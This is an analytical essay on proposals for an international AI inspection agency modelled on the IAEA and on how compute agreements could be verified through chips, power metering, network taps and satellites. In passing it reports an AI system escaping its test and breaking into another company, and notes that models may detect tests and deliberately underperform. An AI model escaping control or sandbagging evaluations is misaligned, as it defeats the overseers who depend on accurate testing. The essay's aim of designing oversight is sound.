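The OPCW's scientists are at least as good at establishing facts as FATF's reviewers, yet FATF's findings hurt a country far more. To punish a chemical attack, governments have to agree on a response and then accept some loss, such as lower exports. Japan didn't need anyone's agreement to refuse a Thai flight, and refusing it protected Japan's own passengers. Banks likewise respond to FATF's grey list out of self-interest.

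Critics object that these systems mainly punish weak countries. When FATF reviewed the United States in 2016, it gave the country the lowest possible grade for transparency about who owns companies, because criminals could easily hide behind anonymous American firms, but it did not list the United States. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine but has not listed Russia either, despite repeated Ukrainian requests. FATF decides by consensus, so a country with enough allies can avoid being listed. Even if FATF listed the United States, banks could hardly treat the country that issues the dollar as too risky to deal with.

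Wealth alone does not keep a country off FATF's grey list. Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, Monaco and Bulgaria have all been on it. In 2024 FATF changed its rules to focus on richer countries and those with large financial sectors. The countries that avoid listing seem to be those that others depend on too much to cut off.

A penalty that restricts access also has little effect on a country that has already lost it. In 2022 Russia put hundreds of leased foreign aircraft on its own register without their owners' consent, so that its airlines could keep flying them despite sanctions. ICAO raised a red flag over this, but Europe and the United States had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines, and Russia kept the aircraft.

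Foreign regulators have had more success restricting a powerful country's products than constraining the country itself. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the deaths to 346, China grounded the model the next day. Dozens of countries followed while the FAA still insisted the aircraft was safe. The FAA gave in and grounded it two days after China did. These groundings are closer to the conditions of sale for AI models that Mottley and Macron proposed at Bridgetown. But the regulators were responding to two fatal crashes, which made their decision much easier.

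## Proposals for an IAEA for AI, and the objections to them

An "IAEA for AI" is shorthand for any international agency that would inspect or audit frontier AI development. The best-known version is in OpenAI's May 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of ability or computing power, and could inspect it, order audits, test it against safety standards and restrict its release. Companies would first adopt some of these rules voluntarily, and individual countries would then make them law. OpenAI also raised the idea of a yearly limit on how fast the most advanced AI could improve. Quartz reported that national governments would still decide questions such as what a chatbot may say.

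UN Secretary-General Guterres backed the idea within weeks, though he and OpenAI have both since become vaguer about inspectors. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, still spoke of "something like an IAEA" at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and wanted it to respond quickly to changing circumstances (Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026)). In May OpenAI supported a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). A month later Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, wrote that there should "ultimately" be an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI projects and slow them down when necessary. They didn't mention inspection or say when the organisation should exist, though they thought AI systems might be doing a significant part of OpenAI's research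 by March 2028.

### The companies' plans of summer 2026

The heads of three leading AI companies published plans for regulating frontier AI within about five weeks of each other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 10 June. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 1 July with a newspaper article, which SiliconANGLE described in *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July.

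| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | The FAA, the American aviation regulator | The IAEA, with aviation and finance bodies | FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers |
| First step | A law requiring outside tests of the largest models | A US-led international forum that sets standards | Voluntary tests up to 30 days before release |
| Source of its power | The government can block a release | Access to frontier models and markets | Later, models that fail cannot enter the US market |
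| Other countries | A coalition of democracies shares chips and denies them to adversaries | Countries that follow the rules get the technology | The American tests become a basis for shared standards |

Amodei's tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could bring on the other dangers sooner. Hassabis's body would be privately run under government supervision and funded mostly by industry. It could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that all three men want the United States to set the terms. None of them asks for foreign inspectors in American laboratories, though Amodei thinks the most powerful AI may one day resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft and may then need much stricter rules.

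Altman's plan is closest to Atoms for Peace, because it offers other countries a technology they want in return for following rules. But the offer depends on the US government continuing to allow access. In June the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, and the company had to withdraw them for a time. A country that had accepted Altman's rules to use American AI could suddenly lose it. The IAEA had a related problem in the 1950s, when the US government preferred to choose its own partners and supply them directly.

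Hassabis wanted his standards body working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In mid-September OpenAI said it was developing the idea with Anthropic and Google. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, had just accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs rules but objected to who would write them (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Hassabis's plan addresses part of this objection by exempting models below the frontier, so a start-up would pay nothing until it caught up. But the body would also decide where the frontier begins, and the companies already at the frontier would pay most of its costs.

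Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary.

The nuclear comparison also came up in the contest to succeed Guterres as UN secretary-general. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) covered Ivonne Baki, Tonga's nominee. She is a former Ecuadorian ambassador to Washington, according to Massoud's *UN secretary general candidate Ivonne Baki calls for Security Council overhaul* (2026). AFP's headline goes a little further than her quoted remarks, which Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) carries in Lithuanian. She said that AI would make a third world war more dangerous, and that humanity most needed to give up nuclear weapons and ensure AI is regulated. She wanted Trump and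 Xi to work together, but did not propose an agency in those remarks. Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, was also a candidate. Envoy's *AI Will Test the Next UN Secretary-General* found that he had offered relatively little on how to govern AI, which he called "in and by itself neutral".

### Three designs by researchers

Researchers have described such institutions in more detail than the companies have. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that certifies countries. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among four bodies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) bases its whole proposal on control of advanced chips.

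| | Who is inspected | By whom | Why a leading state would join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | National regulators | The International AI Organization | To keep selling to other members |
| Ho and colleagues | Possibly states or developers, at a later stage | One of the four bodies | To shape the standards and limit dangers from abroad |
| Belfield | Developers and data centres, then the regulators that oversee them | National regulators, then an International AI Agency | For access to chips, and assurance that nobody is training dangerous models in secret |

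Trager and colleagues propose an organisation that would write minimum standards for regulating civilian AI and check whether each country's regulator met them. Members would refuse imports from uncertified countries if the goods were made with the help of AI. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips, and a country might have to adopt both bans to be certified. The plan borrows from the international bodies that set standards for aviation and for fighting money laundering.

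This design exposes very little, because foreign auditors would study an American regulator's laws, staff and records without needing to see a model. But the method works badly if the government itself is cheating, because the auditors depend on the regulator to tell them what its companies are doing. The plan also excludes military AI, where governments have the most reason to cheat.

The trade ban would not need to be universal. In the low-risk version of the two-state game, a country that rushes alone raises its payoff by 1.2. If losing all its AI-related exports would lower its payoff by 4, buyers of 30 percent of those exports could cancel the gain by refusing them. But the buyers would suffer too. Companies now use AI so widely that a ban on goods made with AI could cover most of what a rich country sells. Few governments would impose that on the United States or China, for the same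 reason that FATF has never put the United States on its grey list.

Ho and colleagues propose four institutions: an expert commission, a body that sets standards and might later monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a large joint research project on safety. Governments have since created a UN scientific panel that resembles the commission. The network of testing institutes does a small part of the standards work. China's proposed organisation could spread access, though on terms set by China. There is still no joint safety project close to the scale Ho and colleagues proposed.

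Separate bodies let governments start with the easiest one, as they did with the panel, but they break up the IAEA's bargain of help in return for inspection. A country could join the access partnership and ignore the monitors unless the rules tied the two together. Even then, the United States and China would gain little from the partnership, because they already have frontier AI.

Belfield sets out four arrangements that could reinforce one another. In the first, each country regulates its own developers. A company would have to tell its government before training a model using more than about 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that would rise over time. Later it might need approval to train the model and separate approval to release it. In the second, an International AI Agency, the "IAEA for AI", would check that countries were applying such rules and eventually try out inspections of data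 centres. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI.

The third arrangement is a Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield compares to the NPT. It would bar countries without a certified system of regulation from importing the most advanced chips. In the fourth, the United States and its allies would train frontier models together in one heavily guarded project.

Access to chips is a strong incentive for most countries to join, though it would be a mixed one for China. Joining could end the American restrictions, but officials in Beijing are wary of depending on American chips. The United States already controls much of the supply, so its reason to join would be reassurance about what other countries are doing.

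An allied project could reduce the risk of disaster by leaving fewer competing teams. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, merging five teams into two cuts the chance of disaster from 80 to 50 percent when enmity is high and no team knows its own or the others' capabilities. But the two remaining teams would be blocs led by the United States and China. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the project's last phase, and by then China would have had years to build a project of its own.

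The national rules underlying these proposals have also proved fragile. Belfield counted President Biden's executive order among the foundations in September 2024, and President Trump revoked it four months later. State laws have filled some of the gap. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, presents the laws of California, New York and Illinois as groundwork for a US-led global framework.

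Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, propose something much stricter. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and bans dangerous research until it can be done safely, while people keep access to current AI. The coalition would have the right members from the start. It would also require the most of both governments, since they would have to give up the AI race as well as accept checks on their AI development.

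### Can anyone inspect software?

The most common objection is that nuclear material is physical and AI is not. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, observe that a nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that inspectors can detect tiny traces of either. AI is "essentially software-based", and anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it.

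Belfield replies that training the largest models requires physical resources. A frontier training run in 2030 might use tens of millions of chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people. The supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each kind of dual-use equipment on the nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

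AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) accepts that the supply chain is narrow but doubts it will stay that way. Smugglers have taken advanced chips to China despite American controls, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and developers keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware.

The reply holds for frontier training, at least for now, because a data centre that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide, but it does not hold for finished models, which fit on a few disks. It also weakens as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, then after a little over three years a developer could reproduce a model that once took 10²⁶ calculations with a tenth as many. A threshold that rose with the frontier would no longer cover this developer, even though a model that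 can help someone make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous as before. An agency could therefore monitor the frontier and give the world some time to prepare, but it could not permanently prevent others from gaining the same abilities.

### Do governments have to agree about the danger?

Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that states act together only after they agree that a threat is real and agree on what it is. Nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities before governments began negotiating over an agency, whereas nobody had established a credible path from AI to catastrophe. Afina and Lewis likewise found "no hard scientific evidence" of such a risk, and worried that talk of extinction was distracting people from harm AI was already causing.

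Part of this is out of date. When they wrote, an AI system escaping its test and breaking into another company was hypothetical, but the UN's scientific panel has since published a brief about a real case. The incident gives governments a specific failure to agree about, though it does not prove that AI could cause a catastrophe.

Another reply, from Brundage in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, is that governments can share some basic aims even if they disagree about the risk of extinction. Nearly everyone opposes AI that escapes human control or helps terrorists make biological weapons. An agency could audit the largest developers against a few minimum standards for preventing these outcomes, which would reassure each side that its rivals were meeting them.

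I find no government on record as favouring either outcome, yet Stewart's condition is still the hardest to meet in Washington. Trump has called warnings about AI's dangers "hoaxes", but his administration agreed to an incident channel with China. Some cooperation is therefore possible without agreement on the larger danger, though inspectors would require much more agreement than a channel does.

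### Private developers and a very useful product

Governments ran the first nuclear programmes, while private companies lead in AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, lists Stewart among several critics who point out this difference.

The objection that private companies develop AI is the easiest to answer. IAEA inspectors already visit privately owned power plants, and chemical weapons inspectors spend much of their time in private factories. In both cases, a government joins the treaty and then requires its companies to comply. The number of companies is also manageable, since Belfield expects five to ten to matter at the frontier.

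The main problem with private developers is that they can pay people who understand frontier models far more than the UN does, and an agency would need those people to carry out its inspections. Hassabis wants industry to fund his standards body for this reason. If industry also funded an international agency, the agency would depend on the companies whose models it might have to fail.

A more serious objection is that countries would give up more by restricting AI than they did by restricting nuclear technology. AI Frontiers notes that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so most countries gave up little when it was restricted. AI has uses in almost every industry. Its strategic value also grows gradually, because a slightly better model brings only a slightly larger advantage. A country's first nuclear bomb, even an old one, changes its position completely.

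Supporters reply that they would restrict only frontier AI. This works for a system of tests and certificates, which delays a developer by some weeks, but much less well for a pause, because companies and armies want frontier models most. Enforcement is also harder if each small step over a limit brings a small advantage, because a developer can take many such steps without any one seeming serious enough for other countries to start a crisis over.

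The critics' preferences are closer to the proposals than the titles of their articles suggest. Afina and Lewis recommend learning from the American drug regulator, which approves products in stages, and from the climate panel. AI Frontiers also names the drug regulator, along with the UN's aviation body, which Trager and colleagues had already used as a model. So some of the disagreement is about the word "nuclear". But a drug regulator has power only over what companies sell in its own country, and it can't find out what a laboratory abroad is doing with an unreleased model.

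### A slow agency with two classes of member

In a 2023 commentary for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Watson wrote that if the alarmists are right and the world relies on something like the IAEA, "we're already doomed". Quartz also found little comfort in the agency's mixed record. Afina and Lewis rejected the nuclear model, but they considered the IAEA itself extraordinarily successful apart from its failure in Iraq.

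Watson is right that the agency cannot stop a determined government. North Korea expelled its inspectors and built a bomb. Supporters can reply that the inspectors had caught North Korea making a false declaration ten years earlier, and that no country is known to have made a bomb from material while it was under inspection. This is a good defence for nuclear weapons, because a warning years ahead is valuable even if governments fail to act on it. It is weaker for AI if the dangerous step takes only weeks.

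The last objection is that a treaty like the NPT, with two classes of member, could not pass today. Hatz reports a similar criticism of AI plans that depend on a "club" of advanced countries. According to one study in that review, the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and rivals are likely to see any plan that locks in one country's lead in AI the same way.

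Most countries would lose little by giving up frontier training runs, which they could not afford anyway, and they might get chips and models in return. Nearly every country accepted a comparable deal in the NPT. India did not, and it might well refuse again, as might other countries with AI ambitions.

China, however, would surely refuse a treaty that put the United States in the upper class and China in the lower one. Both Amodei's coalition and Belfield's allied project come close to this, though Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. The objection is much weaker against a treaty in which the United States and China accept the same limits and the same inspectors. But the two superpowers had an easier task in 1968, because the NPT did not open their weapons plants to inspectors.

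### Iran, and what inspection cannot settle

Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, supports an IAEA for AI and thinks chips are easier to monitor than nuclear material. Writing about Iran during the bombing in June 2025, he said an inspection agency needs access to the right places and a reputation for neutral expertise. The war happened even though the IAEA largely had both and hardly anyone disputed its main findings about Iran's uranium.

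According to Brundage, the dispute was partly about what he calls the last mile. Inspectors could measure uranium, but they could not tell whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a weapon, and American and Israeli officials apparently disagreed about whether they had. He expects a similar problem with AI. It may be feasible to monitor the ten largest data centres but very hard to monitor the thousand largest. It may be harder still to learn that a company has switched off a safety feature because it was slowing down automated research.

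Brundage also worries about breakout time, the time a government needs to get a weapon once it has decided to. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran's at about a year. In AI, the decisive change might take hours or even seconds, though he stresses that nobody knows.

If inspectors visit a data centre on one random day each month, they have about a 23 percent chance of arriving during a violation that takes a week, and about a 3 percent chance if it takes a day. Both figures are below the 30 percent needed to deter cheating in one version of the two-state game. Records might reveal the violation later, but by then the cheating state could have what it wanted. An AI agency would therefore need nearly permanent monitoring, which Brundage suggests trustworthy AI auditors might eventually provide.

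Brundage makes a good argument against expecting too much of inspectors, but it gives little reason to do without them, and he doesn't claim it does. He thinks it plausible that the war would not have happened if the 2015 deal had still been in force. That deal combined inspection with agreed limits and a reason to keep to them.

### Decades of nuclear diplomacy, and a forecast for 2027

Belfield thinks AI institutions may take years or decades to establish, as nuclear ones did. The IAEA opened three years and seven months after Eisenhower proposed it. The NPT took effect 25 years after Hiroshima, and the Additional Protocol, which let inspectors search properly for secret nuclear plants, came 27 years after that.

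There may not be enough time to set up an agency at the pace of the IAEA. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. The update gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If governments proposed an agency next month and moved as fast as they did with the IAEA in the 1950s, it would open in August 2030.

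The forecast could easily be wrong. Until this update, even the member of the group with the shortest timeline gave only even odds of such an AI researcher before 2029, so the group's dates can change a lot. But a government can take the forecast seriously without believing it. If it prepares for 2027 and the danger comes in 2035, it will have built some institutions early, which would do much less harm than being unprepared if the danger came in 2027.

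The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* also treats time as an obstacle to any pause. Anthropic says a useful pause would need several leading laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to check that the others had stopped. Governments could agree on the conditions first. For example, they might agree that if a model escapes its developer's control and copies itself abroad, every laboratory should suspend similar training for a month. This promise would mean little until someone could check that it was being kept, but it would save weeks of argument after an accident.

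The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggests that the United States and China use their new dialogue to write joint guidelines for periods of very rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. Countries with testing institutes would do the same among themselves. Neither step requires a treaty, but the next trade dispute could halt both, and the Chinese and American governments have not yet even agreed on what counts as an incident.

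Governments could also found an agency now with very few powers and add to them later, as they did with the IAEA. But they might cite the agency as proof of action and do nothing more. Trial inspections, like those that preceded the chemical weapons treaty, seem a better use of the next year. British inspectors could start with an American data centre that trains commercial models, and Americans could visit a British one. If the companies found that the inspections had not exposed their secrets, the two governments would have a tested procedure to show China, along with a list of what went wrong.

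## What inspectors could check: chips, data centres and training runs

Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, and most proposals for checking an AI agreement start with that count. They could not tell by looking at the servers whether the machines were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Chips are physical objects, a large training run needs thousands of them, and very few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An agency could therefore follow new chips from a handful of factories to the data centres that install them. Developers also need data, algorithms, skilled staff and electricity, but data and algorithms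 fit on a few disks, and electricity has too many other uses to prove much by itself.

### How many chips a training run needs

The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Belfield's limit, for example, is roughly 10²⁶. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, allowing for the time it spends waiting for data. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes

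10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds in a day) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes. The numbers for other limits follow in proportion:

| Operations | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | Who has chosen this limit |
|---|---|---|---|
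| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 MW | Scher and colleagues, for a ban |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | Al Ramiah and colleagues, for a ban; the EU, for extra duties |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW | Belfield, for notifying the government |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 MW | Two other proposals, for a ban |

The proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand, which matters greatly for inspection. A site with 320,000 chips is one of the largest industrial projects in its country, while 320 chips fit in about 40 servers. A developer can also use fewer chips by training for longer. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips and nearly eight years on 1,000.

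### One rule and six ways to check it

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody may start a training run above 10²⁶ operations without first declaring a set of safety tests and their results. The tests might cover the developer's previous model and a small trial version of the new one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of such rules into four questions. Inspectors would need to establish whether the developer did what it declared, whether that satisfies the rule, whether a known data centre is also doing undeclared work, and whether anyone has a data centre that inspectors don't know about. The last two questions are needed because, as with nuclear declarations, a report can be correct but incomplete.

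A government that wanted to cheat would do so wherever it was least likely to be caught. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of spotting a false declaration but only a 10 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the government's risk of being caught would be about 10 percent. Deterring cheating takes a 30 percent risk in one version of the two-state game.

Baker and his co-authors describe six layers of checks, each of which could in principle answer all four questions.

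| Layer | How it could reveal an untested run | What a rival might learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips sign a record of the code, data and model they used | Little, if the features work, though chip designers may have to disclose their designs | Years away |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips doesn't match the declared work | Models and data, if someone has hidden a spying function in the tap | Years away for the strongest versions |
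| Power meters and other sensors | Chips use more power than the declared work needs | How hard the data centre is working, and when | Sensors exist, but the analysis needs research |
| Whistleblowers | An employee reports it | Anything else the employee chooses to mention | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | People contradict one another | Whatever slips out | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal it | Potentially anything | Already in use |

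Features built into chips would give inspectors the clearest view. One, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without showing it to each other. For example, a Chinese test could run on an American model and reveal only "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a small version of this with Anthropic.

Existing chips are probably not secure enough to stop a government that owns them from cheating. Intel counted 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own security features and those of its competitor AMD. Engineers often can't repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors also may not trust the factory that made the chips.

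Separate devices avoid some of these problems because both sides can examine them and add them to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped hash, or short code, of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The owner would later have to show that its declared work accounts for this traffic. The record would be evidence about what the chips did, but inspectors would still need other methods to judge whether the work was allowed.

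Power meters are simpler but less exact. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and inspectors can estimate their total work to within 5 percent. The owner could divert 5,000 chips without inspectors noticing, and these would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 19 months. At a site with a million chips, the same 5 percent error would hide 50,000 chips, which would finish the run in about two months. Inspectors at large plutonium reprocessing plants have the same difficulty.

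Inspectors could also repeat parts of the declared training and see whether they get nearly the same result. They would need a small group of chips that both sides trust. The inspectors would supply and run these chips, while the inspected government guarded the building and controlled what information left it.

Inspectors would need to repeat only a small sample of the run. If a developer had faked 5 percent of the segments, 59 chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of including a fake one. If the run had 10,000 segments, repeating 59 of them would take about 190 chips over the same 90 days. This assumes that inspectors recognise a fake when they repeat it. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined developer might prepare code or data to pass the check, and that researchers have not fully solved this problem.

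The layers that rely on people need no new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. If 300 people knew about an illegal training run and each independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it is 95 percent. With 30 carefully chosen people, it falls to 26 percent. Regular private meetings with inspectors would make it harder for an employer to silence staff, and limiting the inspectors' questions to what the laboratory had declared would protect its other secrets. But as AI takes over more of the work of building AI, fewer people may know what a laboratory is doing.

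A state can gather intelligence on a rival without its consent, but the findings are less useful for convincing third countries because the state may not want to reveal how it got them.

### Physical access as a substitute for technology

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that most verification methods needed years of research, but that physical access could often replace them. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed.

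They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to customers but too slow to share the updates of a large training run. Under the sample rule, a company that had declared no training could accept this limit instead of letting anyone examine its code.

Scher and Thiergart are right that access can replace much of the technology, but the difficulty then becomes political rather than technical. A team that spends months in a rival's data centre could learn a lot, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive. Video inspection is less invasive because most of the intrusion happens during setup. The paper suggests using checks on exported chips to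 try out methods for later AI agreements, which would at least give companies some experience with them.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules and concludes that, of the six for verifying claims, only physical inspection is fully ready. Chips that count their own operations and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model would suit a treaty well, but both need basic development.

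Ansari cites an estimate that such chip features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. A programme that began next month would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chipmaking is now concentrated enough to make imposing these features possible, and Ansari expects that concentration to last until between 2032 and 2036. Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about a tamper-proof device, which they thought engineers could develop in less than two years and attach to existing chips. Much of the difference comes from not having to wait for new chips to replace old ones.

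These devices have to reveal tampering, but they don't have to prevent it. Anyone can cut an IAEA seal, but inspectors will notice, and Ansari argues for the same standard in AI hardware. A government laboratory could probably alter a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would be impractical. A weakness built into every chip at the factory would be a more serious threat.

To pause training today, governments would probably have to shut whole data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a forum post by a self-described non-expert. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. A pause that stops only training would cost much less than one that stops everything, which is a good reason to fund research on them before there is a treaty.

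Each government would also have to trust the tools, which is easier if its own engineers helped to build them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop such tools together. According to the paper, finding arrangements both would accept will take more research and testing.

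### Which IAEA tools carry over

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme. The prospects for an equivalent vary widely, as three of the tools show.

The IAEA's database of public information is its easiest tool to copy for AI. It collects news reports, company announcements and scientific articles twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard them. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without any government's permission. Voluntary reporting has moderate prospects, since companies already publish documents on the abilities and risks of new models. Krawec rates the prospects for hardware inventories as low, because they would require an international body with the power to demand them.

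The ratings describe how easily someone could start using each tool. I would rank the three in roughly the opposite order for catching cheats. A database of public information will usually miss a secret training run, whereas a full inventory lets inspectors count the chips and compare the total with the records. Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium, because plutonium can get stuck in pipes, while a count of chips should match the records exactly.

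Many of the IAEA's other tools measure nuclear material directly, so they can't be used to inspect AI. Enriched uranium leaves particles behind, but a chip carries no comparable trace of the models it has trained. The IAEA's practice of checking different sources against one another would still work, because a company that lied about a training run would have to make its electricity bills, chip deliveries and employees' accounts match its false report.

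Krawec suggests that the Global Partnership on AI could host research on verification. The work would suit GPAI's experts, and Bucknall and colleagues considered this kind of research relatively safe for rivals to share. But China is not a member, so American and European researchers might spend years on tools that Beijing did not help design and has no reason to trust.

### Abilities are harder to measure than plutonium

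Inspectors who know how much plutonium a country has can estimate how many bombs it could make. Computing power is a much less reliable guide to how dangerous an AI model is. Two developers can each use 10²⁶ operations to train models with very different abilities, and their data centres will look the same afterwards. To find out what a model can do, inspectors have to test it.

Tests can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. If a model fails to break into a protected computer network, it may lack the ability, or the inspectors may have given it poor instructions or tools. It may also have detected the test and deliberately underperformed. To get the best performance from a model, inspectors need expertise close to the developer's, and many people with that expertise work for the companies under inspection.

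The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have maintained nuclear inspectors' expertise by having their agency do advanced research. An AI agency could hire good testers without doing such research, but it might need to build its own frontier models to keep up fully with developers, and few governments would want another competitor.

Inspectors also need to know that the model they test is the one the developer uses, since a developer could submit a harmless version instead. Signed records from secure chips could eventually confirm the match, but today inspectors would depend largely on the developer's cooperation.

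The choice of tester affects how much the developer has to reveal. Baker and colleagues compare three options. A fixed program can give a single yes or no, but it can't follow up on a surprising answer. Human experts can, though they learn a little more about a rival's model from each result they see. An AI tester could also follow up, and its operators could wipe its memory afterwards. But the two governments would have to agree on an AI they both trusted, which might be as hard as agreeing on the test.

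Under the sample rule, inspectors might one day be able to confirm that a developer ran the agreed tests on the declared model and got the scores it reported, but not that a model with those scores is safe. Scher and Thiergart described the science of testing models as at an early stage, and even perfect inspection would provide little protection if the tests were bad.

### Hidden sites, cheaper training and open models

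The research group Epoch AI counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, but Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, think around a million chips could still be unaccounted for. If those were like the chips in the example above, they could carry out about 30 runs of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The chips are probably scattered among many owners, so 30 runs is an upper limit and not evidence of a secret laboratory.

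Large data centres are easy to find by satellite because of their cooling equipment. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, and missed all four of the smaller ones. At 1 megawatt, a data centre's cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

These results assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that deliberate concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that even a seabed site of 100,000 chips is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. Inspectors would be more likely to notice the construction than the finished site.

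Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. One method is to send a chip a coded message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it, and cannot be in Beijing. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location checks as a key proposal for strengthening American export controls.

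Chip smuggling is already large enough to matter. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At $30,000 each, that would be around 5,300 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a year and a half.

Small sites become more dangerous as training needs less computation. If developers could get the same abilities from a tenth of the operations, 1,000 chips could do in 290 days what now takes 10,000, and satellites would probably miss the site. Governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to inspect many more companies and universities. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail first as the limit fell. Tracking new chips and watching known data centres would hold up better.

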